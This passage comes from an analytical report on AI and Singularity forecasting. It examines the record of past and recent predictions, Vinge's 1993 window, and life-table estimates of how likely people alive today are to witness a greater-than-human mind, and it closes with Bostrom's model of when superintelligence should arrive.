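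That is hardly more than chance. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years centred on each person's expected death, about 17% would fall within five years of it. Several people appeared in the collection more than once. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's first account of the data, Sotala counted only one prediction per person and found that 6 of 37, or 16%, fell within five years. He also checked Kelly's looser version of the law, assuming a lifespan of eighty, and found that 31 of 65 predictions fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 after it.

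AI Impacts later removed duplicates and errors from the collection, leaving 65 predictions, and tested the idea in another way. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their own lives, a thirty-year-old would expect to wait about fifty years and a seventy-year-old about ten, so age and expected wait would be strongly correlated. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation is −0.017, practically zero.

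Most of the predictions in these tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* notes that the bias could still affect predictions of mind uploading or the singularity, since people hope that these might rescue them from death.

Vinge's own case is ambiguous. He was sixty when his window opened and would have been 86 when it closed, so his expected death fell inside it. But a window that opens twelve years ahead and lasts twenty-five would include the expected death of almost any man in his late forties. The prediction also doesn't seem to have comforted him. He listed human extinction among the possible results, and wrote that he would sometimes feel more comfortable watching these events "from one thousand years remove ... instead of twenty". That remark implies a date of about 2013, the closest thing to a single date in the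 essay.

Hope of rescue explains the forecasts of late 2026 even less well, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect AI to overtake people soon but are asking the industry to pause.

### Always about twenty years away

People might also prefer a date that is close enough to make their work seem important but too distant for anyone to hold them to it. Armstrong and Sotala found some evidence of this. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. They concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else.

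That conclusion was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded the basis of each prediction, such as a model or an appeal to authority, but they took it to record whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the predictions again using people's actual fields.

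| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small. The collection included only thirteen AGI researchers, so 54% means seven people. But the tendency to predict dates 10 to 25 years away seems to be strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, and much weaker among other AI researchers.

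Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen predictions that had already failed with the whole collection. The two sets had similar waiting times, so they inferred that current predictions probably shared the faults of the old ones. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all the predictions from 1980 have failed, along with two thirds from 1990 and one third from 2000. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all the predictions. Failed predictions normally have shorter waiting times than the rest, so if the two sets look alike, people must have changed the kind of prediction they make.

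Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away, which suggests that people learned little from the years in between. This could happen without any bias. A forecaster who always thinks AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year will always give a median about 23 years ahead, but that forecaster is ignoring everything that happens in the field.

The earliest public predictions were more optimistic. All six from before 1980 were for less than thirty years ahead, the median wait in the whole collection. That would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But in Michie's 1972 survey, the most common answer was more than fifty years. AI Impacts found that dates in surveys are generally about ten years later than those in public statements by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. Platt's complaint was therefore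 fair about the enthusiasts, but they were never typical of the field.

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly gives another explanation for why the event always seems close. An exponential curve on ordinary graph paper appears to shoot upwards at its right-hand end, whatever year that is, so someone who drew the curve in 1800 would have thought the singularity was about to happen. This is a good reason not to read a date from the shape of a curve. It is not an objection to forecasting when a curve will cross a fixed level, such as the performance of the best human researchers, because that date does not depend on how the graph is drawn.

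### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated progress. In October 2026 Todd compared eighteen months of progress with earlier forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
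|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
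| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

Todd was more optimistic than most about the two tests, so the typical forecaster was further off. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. More than a thousand AI researchers had estimated when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carried a million-dollar prize. Their median date was 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

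Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he wrongly assumed it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. On these tests, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will guess far too low.

Most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would last, so one wrong assumption could have caused several of the misses. The table is therefore weaker evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI than its number of rows suggests.

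AI Digest's online volunteers did much better. They made their forecasts for the end of 2025 about a year ahead, and Epoch AI found that most of their median forecasts were close. They expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, which was higher than Todd later expected by the end of 2026, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

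Not all older forecasts were too slow. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article for Asterisk, Scott Alexander checked the 32 specific milestones in the 2016 survey of AI researchers and judged that the researchers' record up to 2023 was "just right" overall. But forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to one analysis.

### Why accuracy on benchmarks may not carry over

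A forecaster who predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at dating the Singularity, which will happen at most once and so gives nobody a chance to practise. Reviewing research on expert judgement, Armstrong and Sotala note that experts do best when problems repeat and they soon find out whether they were right. Benchmarks roughly fit that description, because there are many of them, they give a number, and the results come within a year or two. Todd corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate.

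The two questions may also depend on different kinds of progress. Armstrong and Sotala separate "grind", the steady and fairly predictable result of work and money, from insight, which depends on someone having a new idea. If building a greater-than-human mind takes only more of what has raised test scores, extending the trend should give roughly the right date. But nobody can use the trend to predict when someone will have a new idea, if one is needed, for example about how to train judgement on work that no program can grade.

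"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012) used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, though its great age hinted that it was not about to be solved. A mathematician working with Claude proved it in November 2026. That supports the paper's warning about predicting insight, but it also suggests that AI can supply some of the insight itself.

The same forecasters can also underestimate progress on one kind of question and be right on another. Most of those who underestimated test scores correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment. Moving every forecast earlier in response to the misses would have made the economic forecasts wrong. Todd's forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also prove too high. The creation of a greater mind resembles a benchmark in some ways and a change in society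 in others, so it is unclear which record to apply.

AI forecasters face a similar problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But researchers don't yet know how much this skill declines on other kinds of questions, such as what would follow if a certain candidate won. Asking when superintelligence would arrive if nobody slowed down is a question of that kind, and there are few comparable cases to learn from.

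Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. A less certain forecast gives more weight to both the next year or two and the distant future, so it is different from a forecast that moves the date later.

### Vinge's window

Vinge's own prediction has done better than the ones Platt complained about, although it has not come true. He was right that the Singularity would not happen before 2005, and his prediction that it would happen by the end of 2030 could still prove correct.

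The claim in his abstract, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, looks weaker. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the month the thirty years ended, and its time horizon on software tasks was only three and a half minutes. Developers built the systems of 2026 by extending the same methods, but counting those methods as "the means" would make the claim very easy to satisfy, because the methods behind most inventions exist years before the invention.

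Vinge's prediction has not yet been proved wrong, partly because its window spans 25 years and doesn't end until 2030. He does deserve credit for expecting software to lag behind hardware. AI began solving famous mathematical problems about two decades after supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

Vinge had made a looser prediction in 1986, in the afterword to his novel *Marooned in Realtime*. The novel places the Singularity after 2210, because he needed civilisation to last long enough for his plot. But in the afterword, which Broderick quotes, he told readers that if there was no general war, they would understand the Singularity "by living through it". Someone who read that at twenty in 1986 is now about sixty.

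### The signs he described

The clearest of Vinge's signs is that automation has reached higher levels of work. AI completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. It has also nearly caught up with professional forecasters, whose work is mostly judgement. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 results, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system.

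According to Todd, the unemployment that Vinge expected to follow has not appeared on a large scale. Automation can take over demanding tasks without eliminating the jobs that contain them, especially when AI helps with only about one task in twenty. Only half of this sign has therefore appeared, but since Vinge set no threshold, a believer can say that the rest will follow.

There is no good measure of whether ideas are spreading faster. In 1993 Vinge thought that a radical idea took about eighteen months to become familiar, but he was judging from his own experience and that of people he knew. His idea of the Singularity took much longer. He published it in a popular magazine in 1983, and the heads of large companies began to talk casually of crossing the event horizon about four decades later. He was right that the idea would become commonplace, though one example is weak evidence of how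 fast ideas spread in general.

Vinge also expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press until hardware matched the brain, but they have continued to get it since. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published their objection six years after supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and other prominent sceptics still found a wide audience in 2025 and 2026. Vinge expected hardware performance to level off if no Singularity was coming, but it has not done so.

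### The routes he expected

Vinge was most clearly wrong about the route to superhuman intelligence. He expected intelligence amplification to be easier than AI and thought the Internet was progressing fastest, but in 2026 AI is far ahead of the other three routes.

Vinge reasoned that improving on human beings should take less work than discovering how they think and reproducing that in a machine. AI developers trained neural networks on data without first making that discovery, which Allen had also thought necessary. By 2003 Vinge had come closer to the method that worked, when he wrote that biological models might make it possible to teach machines or let them develop like embryos, though he said programmers might never master this.

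The Internet has not itself become a superhuman intelligence, but it supplied much of the text from which AI systems learned. Vinge had expected work on networks and work on AI to help each other, so he was partly right about the network's importance to AI.

Intelligence amplification has also happened in a milder form. Vinge's example in 1993 was a person with a doctorate and a good workstation, and a researcher directing several AI agents is a much stronger version of the same team. He also suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and later found that Good had proposed such teams in 1965. A human-computer team outperforms the computer alone only while the person adds something. As AI does more of the work alone, the person becomes a supervisor, and amplification stops being a separate route to the singularity from AI.

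Direct links between brain and computer, the more literal kind of amplification, have achieved roughly the most modest of Vinge's hopes. He thought a link of even 100 bits per second would greatly help people disabled by strokes. Brain implants have since let some paralysed people move a cursor or type, but none has made its user more intelligent than any unaided human. Vinge thought a link fast enough for that might need electrodes in place while the brain was still forming, so he suggested experiments on animal embryos.

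Vinge still listed both interfaces and biology as possible routes in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005). Biology has produced no superhuman person so far. A child conceived in December 2026 with an improved brain would be three when his window closes, so only a treatment that worked on people already alive could still produce one in time.

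## The chance that a person alive today lives to see it

Vinge told his readers in 1986 that they would understand the Singularity by living through it. In this report, a person sees the Singularity if they are alive when a greater-than-human mind first exists. Whether they will be depends on when that happens and how long they live, both of which are uncertain. Estimating the chance therefore requires a forecast that spreads its probability over many years, rather than a single date, and a life table that gives the person's chance of surviving to each of those years.

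### Adding up the years

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that the event happens in year *t*, and *S*(*t*) the chance that a person of a given age is still alive in that year. The chance *W* of witnessing it is

*W* = *p*(2027) × *S*(2027) + *p*(2028) × *S*(2028) + *p*(2029) × *S*(2029) + …

and so on for every later year. The values of *p* add up to less than 1 if the event might never happen, and *W* can't be higher than their total, however healthy the person is.

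The median forecast is a poor guide to one's own chance of living to see the singularity, because it leaves out most of the forecast. People often compare it with the year in which they expect to die, much as Maes and Kelly did when they looked for wishful thinking in predictions. Suppose one forecaster gives the singularity a 50% chance of happening in 2030 and otherwise expects it never to happen, while another is sure that it will come in either 2030 or 2035, with equal chances. Both have a median of 2030. A 40-year-old American has about a 50% chance of seeing it if the first forecaster is right and about 98% if the second is.

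Life expectancy, like the median, is a single number that doesn't show the spread around it. According to the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, a woman of 60 has 24.7 years left on average, to about age 85, but about a tenth of women her age die before 70 and a third reach 90. People also tend to remember life expectancy at birth, which is too low for those who are already old. It is 75.8 years for American men, but a man who has reached 80 can expect another 8.5 years.

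### A worked example

The table below sets out three hypothetical forecasts. The early one resembles the Metaculus median of November 2030, and the middle one is close to the 2047 date from the 2023 researcher survey, although both dates are for milestones that only approximate Vinge's event. The late one, with a median around 2088, represents the sceptics' view.

| Period | Early | Middle | Late |
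|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| 2041–2050 | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 2051–2070 | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| 2071–2100 | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| After 2100, or never | 5% | 15% | 40% |

The survival figures come from the same life table, which applies the US death rates of 2023 to the rest of a person's life. Of 100,000 newborn boys, 84,544 would reach 60 and 64,811 would reach 74, so a man of 60 has a 77% chance of living another 14 years. A woman of 60 has an 84% chance. The calculation averages the two sexes, starts at the beginning of 2027, and spreads each forecast evenly over the years of each period. It also assumes that the date of the event has no connection with when people die.

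For a 60-year-old and the middle forecast, the sum looks like this:

| Period | Chance of the event | Average share of 60-year-olds still alive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 10% | 98.1% | 9.8% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 88.9% | 17.8% |
| 2041–2050 | 20% | 67.7% | 13.5% |
| 2051–2070 | 20% | 18.4% | 3.7% |
| 2071–2100 | 15% | Under 0.1% | 0.0% |
| After 2100, or never | 15% | None | 0.0% |
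| Total | 100% | | 44.8% |

More than a third of the probability lies after 2050, but those years add less than four percentage points to a 60-year-old's chance of living to see the singularity, because few of today's 60-year-olds will still be alive then. The same method gives the chances for other ages.

| Age now | Early forecast | Middle forecast | Late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 76% | 47% |
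| 40 | 87% | 64% | 33% |
| 60 | 79% | 45% | 19% |
| 80 | 58% | 20% | 6% |

A man's chance is slightly lower than a woman's. Under the middle forecast, it is 43% for a 60-year-old man and 47% for a 60-year-old woman. The choice of forecast makes a far larger difference, changing the chance almost tenfold for an 80-year-old.

Comparing life expectancy with the median date of 2050 would have misled several of these people. The sum gives an 80-year-old a one-in-five chance of living to see the event, although people that age have only about nine years left on average. It gives a 40-year-old more than a one-in-three chance of missing it, although a 40-year-old can expect to live until about 2067, some 17 years after the median.

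Vinge's own window closes at the end of 2030, and about 96% of Americans aged 60 and 79% of those aged 80 will live that long. Most people old enough to remember him making the prediction will therefore find out whether he was right about the date.

### The date or the chance of never

Two changes to the middle forecast show whether uncertainty about the event happening by 2100 or uncertainty about its timing before then matters more at each age. The first removes the 15% chance that the event comes after 2100 or never, and spreads it over the earlier periods in proportion to their existing probabilities. The second keeps that 15% but spreads the other 85% over the earlier periods in the same proportions as the early forecast.

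| Age now | Middle forecast | No chance of "never" | Early dates, same chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 76% | 89% | 82% |
| 40 | 64% | 75% | 78% |
| 60 | 45% | 53% | 71% |
| 80 | 20% | 24% | 52% |

For a 20-year-old, the chance that the singularity never happens matters about twice as much as its date. Someone that young will probably still be alive in 2070, so whether it comes in 2035 or 2055 makes little difference to whether they see it. At 40, the two matter nearly equally. At 60, the date matters about three times as much as the chance that it never happens, and at 80 about nine times as much.

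So which evidence matters most depends on a person's age. A student has most to learn from arguments about whether machines can surpass people in every kind of thinking, or whether governments will permanently ban the attempt. For a retired person, a dispute over whether AI research is going twice as fast as before or only 1.3 times as fast is much more relevant, because it concerns the next ten years. In the late forecast, most of a young person's chance of missing the singularity comes from the possibility that it never happens. Removing that possibility would raise a 20-year-old's chance of seeing it from 47% to 79%, but an 80-year-old's only from 6% to 11%.

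### How many of the people now alive

Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026) puts the world's population this year at 8.30 billion, based on United Nations figures. To estimate how many of these people will be alive in 2050, we can subtract everyone born in the meantime from the projected population for that year.

Population Clock's *What will the world population be in 2100?* gives a world population of about 9.64 billion in the middle of the century. Liu (2024), in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, gives the United Nations projection of 3.25 billion people under 25 in 2050. The remaining 6.4 billion were born by the middle of 2025. Adding the survivors among children born since then, at roughly 130 million births a year, gives about 6.6 billion people alive today who would still be alive in 2050.

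For later years, the estimate has to use a rougher method, which applies the American survival rates to each age group alive in 2025. Liu gives the numbers of children and young adults, and IndexMundi's *World Age structure* gives the share of people aged 25 to 54, about 41% in 2021.

| Year | People now alive who will still be living | Share of today's population |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 6.6 billion | About four fifths |
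| 2075 | 3.9 billion | Just under half |
| 2100 | 1.3 billion | Roughly 15% |

The rougher method also gives 6.6 billion for 2050. This agreement is reassuring, but it comes partly from errors that cancel. Death rates in most of the world are higher than in the United States today, but the United Nations expects them to fall. The figure for 2100 is the least certain. In the Pew Research Center's analysis of the same projections, 2.4 billion people will be 65 or over in that year. That number is an upper limit, because everyone alive today will be at least 73 by then and can make up only part of that group.

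Drawing straight lines between these points and applying the three forecasts gives an average of about 7.1 billion people now alive who would witness the event under the early forecast, 5.2 billion under the middle one and 3 billion under the late one. The actual number could differ greatly from these averages because, although individual deaths are mostly independent, the event has the same date for everyone. If it happens in 2029, about 98% of the people alive today will see it, and if it never happens, none will.

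### If people live longer

The life table keeps death rates at their 2023 level, but they will probably fall. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects that global life expectancy at birth will rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. In the European Union it was 81.5 years in 2024, and the European Commission projects that by 2100 it will exceed 90 for women and reach at least 86 for men in every member country, according to Xinhua's *EU population to peak in 2029 before long decline* (2026). To include such improvements for the United States, readers can use the Social Security Administration's *Period Life Tables*, which project death rates for each year up to 2100.

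Ordinary medical progress would change the chance only a little. If every death rate fell by a quarter tomorrow, an extraordinary medical success, a 60-year-old's chance under the middle forecast would rise from 45% to about 48%. The gain is small because the extra survivors would live only a few more years, and under the forecast the singularity has only a small probability of arriving in any one of those years.

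Kurzweil thinks medicine will soon add more than a year to life expectancy for every year that passes, which enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity. People who lived until then would, on average, stop getting closer to death. In the extreme case where all deaths stopped at the end of 2035, the same 60-year-old's chance of seeing the singularity would be about 77%, close to the 85% ceiling that the middle forecast sets.

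Demographers project nothing like this. According to the United Nations, world life expectancy rose by 8.4 years between 1995 and 2024, or about three and a half months per year, and is projected to rise by about seven weeks per year through 2054. Some of the past gain came from saving young children, which does not lengthen the life of someone who is already 60.

Faster gains in life expectancy are hard to get. According to the life table, if nobody in the United States died before 65 and death rates after that stayed the same, life expectancy at birth would rise by only about seven years for men and less than five for women. Any large gain has to come from lowering death rates in old age, when the risk of dying rises steeply, from 1.1% a year at 60 to 5.6% at 80 for an American man. Curing diseases one by one would not stop this rise, so Kurzweil's prediction requires treatments that slow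 or reverse ageing itself.

A projection can't rule out such treatments, because it extends past trends and the treatments would break them. But developing them may require AI much better than today's, in which case the Singularity could arrive before the treatments meant to keep people alive for it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) writes that AI just short of human level is unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then spread around the world.

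### If the date moves

A deliberate slowdown would reduce the chances of older people far more than those of younger people. If governments delayed everything in the early forecast by ten years, the chance of living to see the event would fall from 92% to 89% for a 20-year-old, from 87% to 82% for a 40-year-old, from 79% to 62% for a 60-year-old, and from 58% to 17% for an 80-year-old. Forecasts that assume no slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's, therefore overstate the chances, especially for older people.

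A single disaster could also kill people and delay the event. If a nuclear war pushed the date back to 2070, fewer of today's 20-year-olds would live to see it than the life table implies. *S*(*t*) should therefore be the chance of surviving to year *t* given that the event happens in that year, and for late dates this may be lower than the figures above.

After the event, the life table no longer reliably predicts survival, because a mind greater than any human's might cure ageing or kill everyone. A person who dies that same week still counts as having seen the event, so a high value of *W* does not imply a long life. For people who want the medical benefits, the more useful quantity is the chance of being alive when the event happens multiplied by the chance of surviving it.

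### Should people now alive want it sooner?

Bostrom considers that second factor in a working paper, asking when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people who already exist matter. He thinks critics who liken its development to Russian roulette forget that everyone is already going to die. He compares it instead to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

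His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

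(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The 97% threshold depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, because the comparison would be between 60 years and 40. It would also vary much more with age. With American life expectancies, a 20-year-old should then accept a risk of up to 25% and an 80-year-old up to 69%, compared with 96% and 99% under the 1,400-year assumption. Anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would cure ageing has reason to reject the 97%, even if they share Bostrom's concern for people now alive.

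The comparison with "never" also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, which Bostrom's next models include. Delay allows more safety research, but about 170,000 people die each day in the meantime. He finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most, and is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little unless the risk is so high that nobody should launch at all.

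In many of his scenarios, the best course is to move quickly until the system exists, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. Researchers would learn most during the pause because they could test the system itself rather than only its predecessors. He warns that a badly organised pause could do more harm than good.

These models probably overstate the harm of short delays. To get an average of 40 remaining years of life, Bostrom gives everyone the same one-in-40 risk of dying every year. In a population of 8.3 billion, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, but the actual figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. Real deaths are concentrated among the old, so a year's delay would deprive about 0.75% of people now alive of their chance to see the event, not 2.5%. Ignoring smaller effects, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe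 by more than that fraction of the chance of success. If a launch today had an 80% chance of going well, a year of research would have to cut the risk by two percentage points at Bostrom's death rate, but only 0.6 points at the real one.

He also considers preferences that make people more cautious. Some people care less about the distant future, and most would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Both attitudes usually lengthen the best delay. Better medicine in the meantime could also lengthen it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths during a 50-year wait than now occur in ten years.

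Age matters in these models, as it does in the witnessing table. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch. However, a launch can raise the average lifespan even when the risk that it kills everybody is just under 97%, only because the survivors in the remaining outcomes live for so long.

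Some people near the age at which Bostrom's argument should start to appeal to them reject it outright. Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he fears AI will kill him before he turns 65, and he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says in a note at the head of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper omits other important factors that a full answer would need. The largest is the interests of future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe but little if superintelligence came a few decades later.
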